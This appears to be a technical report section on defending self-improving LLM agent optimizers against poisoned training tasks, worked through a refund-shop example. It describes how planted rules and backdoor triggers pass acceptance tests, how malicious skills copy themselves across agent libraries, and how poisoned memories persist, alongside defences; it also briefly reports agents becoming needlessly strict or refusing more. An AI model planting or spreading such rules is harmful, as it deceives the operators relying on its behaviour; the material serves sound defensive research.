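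The training tasks all came from the source the developer wanted to learn from, so none of them count as contamination and ε is zero in Huber's model. But they included no harmful requests. Trimming would have nothing to remove, and a certificate against poisoned tasks could hold while the agent became less safe. The developer has to add the missing cases instead. When the agents also learned from refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but completed fewer legitimate ones.

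SED can also go wrong without an adversary. Noor and Jiang found that its judge sometimes labelled harmless actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as attacks, which could produce needlessly strict policies. They did not measure how often this happened. A developer whose agent becomes less safe after learning should therefore repeat the optimization on trusted tasks alone before blaming an outsider.

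### Why the critiques alone cannot decide

Suppose two of the refund shop's 42 critiques recommend skipping the order check for the named vendor. The shop might have an agreement under which the vendor checks its own orders, in which case the advice is true but rare. Or there might be no agreement, and an adversary planted both tasks. The argument that no aggregator can always tell these cases apart has three premises:

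1. The aggregator's decision depends only on the critiques.
2. The same 42 critiques could arise whether or not the agreement exists.
3. The shop should adopt the lesson if the agreement exists and reject it otherwise.

The aggregator therefore makes the same decision in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Randomizing does not solve this, because an aggregator that adopts the lesson with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q if the agreement exists and q if it does not, and at least one of these is 50% or more. This applies to a median, a vote and even the most capable language model.

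The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because planted tasks may leave traces. BadEvolve's poisoned tasks had near-copies among the clean ones. Looking for such traces is worthwhile, but an adversary can imitate honest tasks more closely, and SkillPoison used real attempts with real results. A language model may also encode the fact that shops rarely exempt vendors from checks. Using this outside information violates the first premise, and it helps only with lessons that can be checked against general knowledge, not with those about a shop's private agreements.

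The argument casts doubt only on lessons with no more support than an adversary could plant. An adversary who can add only three tasks could not have produced the 24 critiques about order numbers, so the shop can trust that most of those came from honest tasks.

### What a support threshold gives up

Like a minimum cluster size, a support threshold cannot keep the gift lesson and reject the vendor rule. This table shows what happens if an optimizer adopts a lesson only when at least t tasks support it:

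| Threshold t | Gift lesson | Vendor rule, two planted tasks | Vendor rule, three planted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Adopted | Adopted | Adopted |
| 3 | Rejected | Rejected | Adopted |
| 4 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

In general, an optimizer can resist k planted tasks only if it requires at least k + 1 supporting tasks before accepting a lesson. That threshold also rejects every true lesson with k or fewer supporting tasks.

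Collecting more clean tasks helps if the number of planted tasks stays fixed. With three planted tasks, the threshold has to be four supporting tasks. If every relevant task produces a supporting critique, a lesson that applies to 5% of clean tasks has a 14% chance of reaching that threshold with 40 clean tasks, 74% with 100 and 99% with 200.

More data do not help in the same way if the adversary always supplies a share ε of the tasks, because the threshold then has to rise with the size of the pool. However many tasks the shop collects, a true lesson can reliably pass only if it applies to more than

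ε/(1 − ε)

of the clean tasks. That is 5% when two of 42 tasks are poisoned and 50% when 20 of 60 are. To protect rare lessons, the shop therefore needs a limit on how many tasks an adversary can add, as well as a larger pool.

### The same limit in numeric learning

Researchers on distributed training met this problem when they dropped the assumption that all honest workers have similar data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that an odd gradient may come from an attacker or from an honest worker with rare data, and that the server cannot tell which. They proved that for any training algorithm there are problems on which the squared length of the gradient at its final answer, which would be zero at the true optimum, is at least of the order of

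δζ²

where δ is the share of bad workers and ζ² is the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. The error therefore grows with both the corrupted share and the honest disagreement. Longer training does not remove it.

Robust averages can lose rare data even without an adversary. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 20 honest workers, with different digits on different workers and some digits much rarer than others. In a separate experiment, where all digits were equally common, five of 25 workers were bad and copied the gradient of one honest worker:

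| Aggregation | Accuracy with rare digits, no bad workers | Accuracy with five copying workers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |

The low scores without bad workers correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. In the copying experiment, the bad gradients were identical to an honest one, so no filter could identify them by value. Averaging random pairs of gradients before taking the geometric median raised its accuracy to 97.3% and 91.2%, but critiques cannot be averaged this way.

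Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a precise bound for a single aggregation step. Suppose at most f of n inputs are bad. A method F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any inputs and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖², summed over i in S

where x̄_S is the average of the group. The bound has to hold for every possible S because nobody knows which inputs are honest. It limits the squared error to κ times the disagreement within the honest group, so a smaller κ is better. If a server uses such a method in gradient descent, the squared length of the final gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that shrinks as training continues. G² is an upper limit on the honest disagreement, like ζ².

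No method can achieve a κ below f/(n − 2f). The proof uses the same kind of argument as the vendor example, and the refund data illustrate it. Each of the 42 tasks gets a 1 if its critique supports the gift lesson and a 0 otherwise, which gives two 1s and 40 zeros. If an adversary had planted the two 1s, the honest tasks would all agree on 0, the right-hand side would be zero, and F would have to return 0. In fact, the 1s are honest and two of the zeros come from vendor tasks, so the true support is 2 of the 40 honest tasks, or 5%. But F receives the same numbers and must still return 0. Allowing for this error requires a κ of at least 2/38, or about 0.053.

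Applied to critiques, the bound could limit the error in a lesson's estimated support. If a share p of honest tasks supports a lesson, their disagreement is p(1 − p), so a robust estimate of p would be off by at most √(κp(1 − p)). Even with the smallest possible κ, the estimate for the order-number lesson could be 11 percentage points too low, but it would still be at least 49%. The estimate for the gift lesson could be five points too low, which would reduce it to zero. That is a small error in an average, but dropping the lesson means continuing to refuse valid refunds for gifts. The bound would also cover only the count of supporting critiques, not the text that a model writes from them.

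Karimireddy and colleagues show that the limit on accuracy disappears if one model can satisfy all the honest workers and their disagreement shrinks quickly enough as training succeeds. Their average squared disagreement must stay below B² times the squared length of the average gradient, with B² less than 1/(60cδ), where δ is the share of bad workers and the constant c describes the quality of the aggregation method. Rare lessons do not meet this condition. If a share p of the tasks all need the same change and the others need none, B² must be at least (1 − p)/p, which is 19 when p is 5%. With two bad tasks among 42 and c = 1, the condition holds only if B² is below 0.35.

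### Counting sources instead of tasks

A record of each task's *provenance*, meaning who supplied it, can add information that the critiques may lack. If the shop counts each customer only once, three planted tasks from one account provide no more support for a lesson than one would.

Chen and colleagues, who attacked SkillClaw's pooled sessions, tested a small version of this idea. Their check accepts a lesson only if its support comes from at least three users in separate clusters, and it penalises closely matching text. It blocked all 25 attacks from a single cluster and accepted the one diverse, honest example they tried. One example is too few to estimate how many true lessons such a check would lose. The check would reject the gift lesson, for instance, because it has only two supporting tasks.

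One adversary can also open many accounts, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. The shop then has the same problem with accounts as with tasks, because two gift customers can look the same as two accounts run by one person. The easier accounts are to get, the less a limit per account helps. The shop could count only customers who have completed a purchase, so that each extra vote would cost money.

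*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a design in which untrusted information gains authority only if at least two independent trusted parties support it or the user authorises the specific action. An internal registry and a bank would count as two parties, but two copies of a web page would not. Ordinary accounts don't count, so an optimizer using this rule could never accept a true lesson on the word of customers alone.

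A system also has to give provenance enough weight. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the source label was one term in a score that ranked stored memories. It could outweigh a difference in text similarity of up to 0.175, but the poisoned entries gained 0.32 by resembling the question, and the defence worked no better than having no defence. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) instead uses the lower of two scores, one for the source and one for the content, so a confident tone cannot make up for an untrusted source. A provenance check in *Forget to Improve* (2026) cut the success rate of attacks passed between agents from more than 60% to 3%, although forged origins weakened the protection. All three papers study stored memories, so they are only indirect evidence for critique-driven optimizers.

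Labels can also disappear when a model rewrites the text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem in memories that a model writes from labelled records, and its defence treats the platform's metadata as authoritative. An optimizer rewrites its material several times, so a program should store each task's source separately from the text and link it to every edit the task influenced.

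### Re-running a lesson on trusted tasks

A developer can also test a lesson by running the agent with and without it. *ExpGuard* (2026) restores the agent to the same point in a task and continues once with the original experience and once with a neutralised rewrite. It labels the experience as an attack risk if the attack succeeds only with the original. This isolates the effect of one experience, but someone has to specify in advance what counts as a successful attack.

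The refund shop can test each lesson on past orders of the kind it covers. For the vendor rule, staff can take past orders from that vendor, decide from the written policy which refunds were valid, and run the agent on them. If the shop has no agreement with the vendor, the rule will produce wrong approvals. On past gift orders, the gift lesson will correct wrong refusals. A general set of trusted tasks might include no orders from the vendor and so fail to expose the rule.

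Two studies offer evidence that such tests help. Noor and Jiang had a model write eight legitimate requests related to each new security policy, then narrowed any policy that was too broad. They also tried giving SED a matching harmless example while it wrote the policy. These were the success rates on legitimate tasks:

| Condition | Nemotron agent | gpt-oss-120b agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no fix | 52% | 44% |
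| Matching harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Tests with generated requests | 88% | 60% |
| Clean | 100% | 100% |

SED still blocked every test injection, but neither fix fully solved the problem. The agent applied some policies too cautiously even though they included the right exceptions, so testing the agent's behavior is safer than checking only the wording of a rule.

Wang and colleagues had the agent look for a wider range of cases before adopting a rule, which cut OEP's success rates from 52–72% to 27–46%. Having several agents debate the rule worked better, cutting the rates to 21–31%. These tests measured only the attack's effects, so they do not show how many good lessons the defences would reject.

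Generated tests work best when general knowledge is enough to determine the right answer, as when a user wants to invite a colleague. A model could write plausible refund requests for the vendor, but someone would have to tell it whether the shop has an agreement.

### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer who reads only the critiques has the same evidence as the aggregator. But the reviewer can also check other records, such as the shop's order database and contracts. Two quick searches there can distinguish a planted lesson from a rare true one when no support threshold could.

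There is less evidence for human review than for the other two methods. Chen and colleagues recommend that every update include a record of its supporting users and any evidence against it for maintainers to inspect, but they did not test whether maintainers would catch a planted lesson. Reviewers could also approve edits too quickly if the optimizer sends them every one.

The shop could reduce that load by sending reviewers only the lessons with no more support than an adversary could plausibly plant. Better-supported lessons would go straight to the usual acceptance test. Review would delay people with rare but valid requests, so until someone checks the gift lesson, the agent should pass gift refunds to staff instead of refusing them.

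## Acceptance tests and what persists across rounds

An edit usually has to pass an acceptance test before it enters the agent text, whether or not a person has reviewed it. A program compares scores on held-out tasks before and after the edit and rejects the edit if the score falls, so the wording of a critique cannot sway the result. The test provides robustness by rejecting harmful edits and does not need to identify the planted critique.

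The test protects only what the held-out tasks measure. The vendor rule leaves the refund agent's score on clean tasks unchanged, so it passes a test that only forbids a lower score. SkillOpt's stricter test, which requires an improvement, would reject the vendor rule on its own. But if the editor puts the rule in the same candidate as the order-number lesson, the gain from the true lesson gets the planted rule accepted too. Testing each edit separately prevents this but takes more runs.

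### How small a loss a test can detect

If an agent passes a share p of tasks, the standard error of its score on n random tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy and 40 tasks, that is 6.3 percentage points. The table shows the chance that an edit passes a test on 40 fresh tasks if the developer knows the agent's starting accuracy exactly and accepts any score at least that high.

| True fall in accuracy | Agent starts at 80% | Agent starts at 100% |
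|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 100% |
| 1.1 points | 52% | 64% |
| 5 points | 30% | 13% |
| 10 points | 11% | 1.5% |
| 20 points | 0.6% | 0.01% |

When starting accuracy is 80%, the test rejects 41% of edits that have no effect and accepts about half of those that lower accuracy by 1.1 points, the average drop in clean accuracy that BadEvolve caused. It reliably stops only large losses. Trying several candidates weakens the test further. If three candidates each lower accuracy by five points and their results are independent, at least one passes 66% of the time.

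A fall of 1.1 points equals two standard errors when

n = (2/0.011)² × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 5,300

Even with 5,300 tasks, a developer who acts only when the measured fall reaches two standard errors would detect the fall only about half the time, because the measured fall varies around the true one. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 10,700 tasks. These figures also assume that the developer knows the baseline exactly. A developer who estimates it from a separate sample needs twice as many tasks for each version.

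Running both versions on the same tasks is more efficient because the two get the same result on most of them. If the edit changes the result on 3% of tasks, with a net loss of 1.1 points, about 1,000 tasks are enough for the loss to reach two standard errors. That is still 25 times as many tasks as the refund shop has.

Small losses can also add up. If the optimizer compares each candidate only with the previous version, ten edits that each lower the agent's accuracy by 1.1 points can lower it by 11 points without any single test showing a clear drop. The shop should therefore occasionally compare the current text with the original as well, since an 11-point loss is much easier to detect.

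### Triggers that the test never includes

A larger test does not help if the trigger never appears in it, as with a phrase that only the adversary uses. A natural trigger, such as a vendor's name, is easier to find. If 1% of refund requests involve the vendor, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But one failure changes the average by only a third of a percentage point, so someone has to check each failure or compare results by vendor.

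Even a test that includes the trigger may miss the behaviour if it checks only final answers. Lin and colleagues tried a weaker attack than BadEvolve on questions about tables, using Trace2Skill and GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy was 82.2% without the trigger and 82.4% with it, although the agent produced the planted extra output on 60% of the triggered tasks. With SkillOpt on the same questions, the trigger cut accuracy from 81.4% to 57.4%, so an accuracy test would have exposed that attack if the tester had known the trigger. Checking for unexpected links, tool calls or payments would cover behaviour that leaves the answer correct.

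### What a small trusted set can still catch

A trusted set is one whose instructions, data and reference answers the adversary neither wrote nor changed. Otherwise, the test can favour the adversary. For example, if the two vendor tasks end up in a held-out set of 42, the vendor rule raises the score by 4.8 points.

Besides measuring an average, forty trusted tasks can serve as must-pass tests if the agent already passes them reliably. The last column of the table shows that an edit that breaks 10% of them has only a 1.5% chance of passing all forty, while a harmless edit never fails. The shop could keep a set of these tasks and add a gift order once the agent has learned to handle gifts, so that a later edit cannot remove that lesson unnoticed. These tasks cannot show that an edit improves anything, so the shop also needs tasks that the agent still fails.

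The shop can also build tests for particular kinds of harm. It could take one refund request that the agent should refuse and run it once with each vendor's name. With 200 vendors, this takes 200 runs, and a rule that depends only on the name would produce a different decision for that vendor. Staff could then check whether a contract justifies the difference. This method finds the planted rule even if nobody suspects that vendor, but it fails if the rule also requires another condition, such as a phrase in the customer's message.

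### STEVE and its non-regression test

*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an acceptance test with a restriction on what the critic reads. Its optimizer criticises only failures, because critiques of correct answers can do harm. In one example, rewriting a prompt once from a critique of a wrong answer raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 88.9%, while rewriting the same original prompt from a critique of a correct answer lowered it to 38.5%. But after 12 rounds of criticising only failures without an acceptance test, the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and its accuracy had fallen back to 73.2%.

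The optimizer takes four failed tasks in each round and writes three candidate prompts. It tests each candidate on those four tasks and on 20 others, drawn afresh each round from the training tasks that the starting prompt solved. A candidate's score is

I − λₜ · max(0, R), with λₜ = 1.5 + 0.1t

where I is the average improvement on the failed tasks, R is the average loss on the other 20, and t is the round, counted from zero. The optimizer adopts the highest-scoring candidate if its score is above zero. At the end, it picks the best prompt from all the rounds using a separate validation set.

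This test is less strict than rejecting any drop in performance on solved tasks. In the first round, a candidate that fixes one of the four failures can break three of the 20 solved tasks and still pass, because 0.25 − 1.5 × 0.15 is slightly above zero. By the twelfth and last round, the same candidate would fail if it broke two.

Xu and colleagues separated the effects of the two ideas on three benchmarks, with GPT-3.5 as the agent and GPT-4o as the critic and editor:

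| Version | Grade-school maths | Yes-or-no questions | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct answers only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| All answers | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Failures only, no acceptance test | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Complete optimizer | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

Over a full run, critiques of correct answers did little good or harm, leaving accuracy within two points of the starting prompt's. The acceptance test added 1.7 to 3.5 points. Each benchmark had only 100 test questions, so these gains are about one standard error, although all three are positive. The "all answers" scores are identical to those the paper gives for TextGrad, which has neither feature, so they may reflect the absence of both.

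The wider results are stronger evidence of stability. Across ten benchmarks and three critic models, STEVE raised accuracy by an average of 15.7 points and TextGrad by 8.2. TextGrad's final accuracy was lower than its starting prompt's in five of the 30 combinations, which never happened with STEVE. With the newer GPT-5.4 models, STEVE beat TextGrad by 8 and 10 points on two hard reasoning tasks, but by only 0.1 on mathematics and 0.5 on data-science code.

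It remains unclear how many solved tasks are best to test on. On object counting, accuracy was 92.0% with five tasks, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40, but these differences could easily be noise. Testing three candidates on 24 tasks each takes 72 agent runs per round.

None of these experiments included an adversary, and two features of the design would help one. Criticising only failures, as SkillGrad does, can raise the adversary's share of the tasks that the critic reads. If the refund agent still fails four clean tasks and both vendor tasks, the adversary controls a third of the pool, and a batch of four drawn from it contains at least one vendor task 93% of the time.

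The solved tasks can be poisoned as well. The refund agent's starting prompt leads it to approve refunds without checking, and the vendor tasks' false reference answers mark this as correct. Both vendor tasks would therefore join the 14 clean tasks that the agent already handles. If an edit taught the agent to check order numbers, the test would count its two refusals as losses and penalise a correct edit. Once the agent checked order numbers, the vendor tasks would become failures for the critic to explain. A candidate with the vendor exception would fix them without breaking any clean task, so the test would accept it. Drawing the solved tasks from a trusted source would remove the unfair penalty, but the failed tasks used for scoring have to come from a trusted source too, because the test would otherwise still reward the exception for fixing the vendor tasks.

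### GEPA's selection rule and one poisoned task

Always continuing from the prompt with the best average can leave an optimizer stuck. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep a pool of prompts instead and divide the training tasks into feedback tasks, which the critic reads, and selection tasks, which it does not. Each round works as follows:

1. The optimizer finds the prompts that have the best score, or share it, on at least one selection task.
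2. It removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every selection task and better on at least one.
3. It picks one of the remaining prompts at random, with a probability proportional to the number of selection tasks on which that prompt is best.
4. It rewrites the prompt using critiques from a small batch of feedback tasks.
5. If the new prompt scores higher on that batch, it joins the pool and the optimizer tests it on all the selection tasks.

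When the budget runs out, the optimizer returns the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

With the small Qwen3 8B model, this rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always continuing from the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the best four. It can also preserve rare lessons. For example, it can keep a prompt that handles gift orders because that prompt is best on a single gift task, even if its average score is mediocre.

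The same property protects a planted rule. The following example comes from analyzing the algorithm, since Agrawal and colleagues did not test poisoned tasks. Suppose the selection set has 40 clean refund tasks and one vendor task, and only one prompt in the pool solves the vendor task. No other prompt can dominate it, because every other prompt does worse on that task, so it stays available for rewriting even if it fails all 40 clean tasks. A new prompt can displace it only by solving the vendor task too.

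A prompt this bad would rarely matter. If three good prompts are each best or tied for best on 35 clean tasks, the optimizer picks the bad one with probability 1/106 in each round. Over 100 rounds, it would have a 61% chance of picking the bad prompt at least once, but it would not return that prompt at the end, because it chooses the final prompt by average score. A prompt that contains all the true lessons and also the vendor exception is more dangerous. The optimizer would pick it about as often as the other good prompts, and the poisoned task would add 2.4 points to its final average. To beat it outright, a clean prompt would have to solve at least two more clean tasks than it does.

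The adversary also needs to get the planted rule into a prompt, which the optimizer writes only from feedback tasks. If the shop randomly splits its 42 tasks in half, the two vendor tasks land in different halves 51% of the time. Using only trusted tasks for selection would remove the vendor rule's advantage. Requiring a prompt to be best on two tasks would have the same drawbacks as a support threshold.

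### Why a written rule stays

Suppose a planted rule gets past the test. In numeric training, later clean steps can undo a past mistake. Take a loss shaped like a bowl with curvature μ, and let eₜ be the distance of a weight from its best value. A clean gradient step with step size η gives

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ημ) · eₜ

If ημ is 0.1, 20 clean steps shrink the error to 12% of its original size, even if no one knows the error exists.

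A sentence in a prompt, by contrast, stays in full until an edit deletes it, and the editor has no reason to delete it unless a critique identifies a problem. The difference is smaller for behaviour with a rare trigger. If no clean data involve the vendor, the loss is flat in the relevant direction, so μ is zero and the numeric error does not shrink either. But a text rule can survive even when clean tasks contradict it, because the editor may add an exception instead of removing the rule.

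A two-state model illustrates what follows. The numbers are invented. In each round, a planted rule that is absent enters the agent text with probability a, and one that is present disappears with probability r. In the long run, the rule is present for a share

a/(a + r)

of the rounds. With a 2% chance of entering and a 5% chance of removal, the share is 2/7, or about 29%. The rule takes 50 rounds on average to enter and then stays for 20. A developer who looks only at the 2% would greatly underestimate the exposure.

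| Chance of entering | Chance of removal | Share of rounds with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 0% | 100% eventually |

Halving the chance of entry helps as much as doubling the chance of removal. The vendor rule probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because ordinary refund tasks give the optimizer no reason to remove it. The model assumes both chances stay constant, but a planted rule can make further copies of itself more likely.

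### Copies that outlive the original

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of copying in coding agents that share a library of tools, called skills. For each task, the agent reads the most relevant tools, writes a new one and stores it in the library. With eight malicious tools planted among 232 ordinary ones, the agents wrote and stored new malicious tools on 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 tasks, depending on the model.

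They then removed the planted tools after the first round and continued for five rounds, replacing half the library each round. The share of tasks that produced a malicious tool rose to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next and rose about five points, to 29.4%, with Gemma 4. It stayed level with Devstral and declined slowly with GPT-OSS. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, it returned to the baseline immediately.

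Wu and colleagues explain the differences with a formula from the study of epidemics. The expected number of new malicious tools that each existing one produces per round is

ρ = c · q · φ

where c is the chance that the agent copies the malicious part after reading the tool, q is how many times per round agents retrieve the tool, and φ is the share of tools that survive replacement. The number of copies tends to grow if ρ is above one and die out if it is below one. DeepSeek copied most readily in the initial test, but its tools were so specific that later tasks did not retrieve them. Qwen wrote general tools that kept turning up. The formula is only a rough guide, since the estimates for DeepSeek predicted that the copies would spread. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar copies crowded each other out of the search results.

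Unlike in this set-up, the adversary of a critique-driven optimizer supplies tasks rather than tools. But an editor also reads existing skills when it writes new ones, and the formula suggests that a rule planted in a general, frequently used skill would be the most likely to spread.

Deleting source records can also leave derived skills in place. In *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system turned poisoned records of past tasks into skills. The skills triggered the planted behaviour on ten of 25 test tasks while the records existed and on eight after the records were deleted, so the paper reports 80% persistence. Because the system stores skills separately from the records, the drop may be due to chance rather than the deletion. The experiment used one model, and two automatic detectors judged whether the selected skill broke a policy, so no agent caused actual harm.

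Searching the skills for harmful content would have been a poor substitute for tracing their origin. An LLM judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that the system derived from them. In the coding experiments, a blocklist naming every planted tool matched none of 275 malicious copies. Ying and colleagues recommend linking each skill to its source records, so that deleting a record prompts a review of everything derived from it.

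Memory systems have the same problem. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents whose memory drops the oldest text when it is full. Ordinary planted instructions disappeared as newer text replaced them, but when an attack made the agent keep renewing the planted text, that text was still in memory after 20 unrelated tasks in every run. In a separate comparison, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored raw history, and between 3% and 15% of the time when it stored a written reflection or a refined lesson instead. Rewriting experience therefore removes most planted text of this kind, but whatever remains has many chances to take effect in an optimizer that runs for many rounds.

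Persistence also depends on what else the memory contains. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed one poisoned observation in an agent's first task and followed its effect for up to 60 sessions with five memory systems. The effect faded in four of them, but with the fifth, Letta, the agent still carried out the planted behaviour in about 15% of late sessions. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and the highest rate in any system was 5.3%. Harmless material competes with poison for retrieval, but this protection disappears if an optimizer writes the planted rule into a prompt that the agent reads every time.

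MemoryDojo also distinguishes the original poisoned entry from later copies. When attacks were tuned to each memory system, 37% to 63% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one copy, which deleting the original would not have removed.

### Rollback

A developer who discovers a planted rule can suppress its effects, but removing it is the safer aim. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested two additions to the system prompt meant to suppress malicious skills. They reduced harmful replies but also made the agents refuse more often, and the agents kept storing and developing the malicious skills.

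*Rollback* restores an earlier version of the agent text. It is fast and needs no new optimization, but the developer has to know when the vendor rule entered. If it entered in round 12 and the shop finds it in round 30, a full rollback discards every true lesson from the 18 rounds in between. Deleting only the rule keeps those lessons but may leave in edits that the rule influenced. Provenance records would help the shop find those edits.

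Rollback also has to cover everything the optimizer reads. SkillGrad, for example, keeps a memory of recurring patterns and could write the rule again from it after someone restores the skill file. The poisoned tasks have to come out of the pool too. In the two-state model, rollback removes the rule once but leaves the 2% chance that it enters again unchanged.

### Expiry

*Expiry* deletes a rule after a fixed number of rounds unless new evidence supports it, so it works even if nobody has noticed the poisoning. If every rule in the two-state model expires after ten rounds, a planted rule stays for an average of 8 rounds instead of 20 and is present in 14% of rounds instead of 29%.

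To decide whether to renew the rule, the shop would have to remove it temporarily and check whether the agent starts to fail on trusted tasks. If untrusted tasks counted, an adversary could renew the rule by submitting another poisoned task. Counting recent critiques would not work, because an optimizer that criticises only failures stops producing critiques once the agent has learned the lesson.

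Rare lessons are again the most at risk of expiring. If 5% of trusted tasks involve gifts and the shop tests four random tasks per round, the lesson has a 13% chance of expiring because no gift order appears in ten rounds. Keeping a gift order in the must-pass set avoids this. Expiry should be counted from the date the rule first appeared, because the attack on the web agents survived by having its text written again and again.

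The effect of expiry also depends on what replaces the expired text. In the coding experiments, Wu and colleagues varied how much of the library they replaced each round, leaving the planted tools in place. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, malicious copying declined when they replaced a quarter, levelled off at about 53% of tasks when they replaced half, and reached 60.1% and was still rising when they replaced three quarters. Faster turnover increased copying because the replacements were the agents' own new tools. Expiry can have the same effect if the optimizer draws replacement text from contaminated tasks or from skills that already contain copies.

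Wu and colleagues propose a *quarantine* to break this cycle. New tools go into a store that agents cannot search, and move to the shared library only after a curator signs them. This stops unapproved copies from spreading, but it does not stop the originally planted tools from doing harm, and it depends on the curator recognising malicious code. The refund shop could similarly keep new rules out of the text the editor reads until they pass a trusted test or a staff review.

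### Re-deriving the text from scratch

The most thorough cleanup is to discard the agent text, remove the suspect tasks and run the optimizer again from the original prompt. If the developer also clears the optimizer's memory, nothing in the new text can come from the removed tasks. Retraining a large model this way is usually too expensive, but optimizing a prompt is cheap. Xu and colleagues estimate that one complete run on object counting, with 2,298 agent calls, costs about $4. A run would cost much more with agents that use tools for a long time on each task.

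Starting each update from the original text instead of the latest version also limits how much earlier rounds can influence later ones. A task from an earlier update can then affect a new update only if that task is still in the pool.

Re-deriving the text doesn't remove a rule that the optimizer would learn again from a poisoned task, so the developer still has to find the bad tasks. The shop could divide its tasks by customer or source into 15 groups and run the optimizer 15 times, leaving out a different group each time. At $4 a run, this would cost about $60. If a rule disappears when one group is left out, it depends on that group, and staff can look there first. The method works poorly if the adversary has spread tasks over several groups. It also can't settle whether a rule is true, because the gift lesson might disappear with one group too.

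An optimizer's results vary between runs, so the shop would have to repeat each comparison a few times to separate the effect of a missing group from chance. For the same reason, the new text may lack true lessons that the old one contained. The shop should test the new text on the must-pass tasks before using it, and keep the old version long enough to compare the two.
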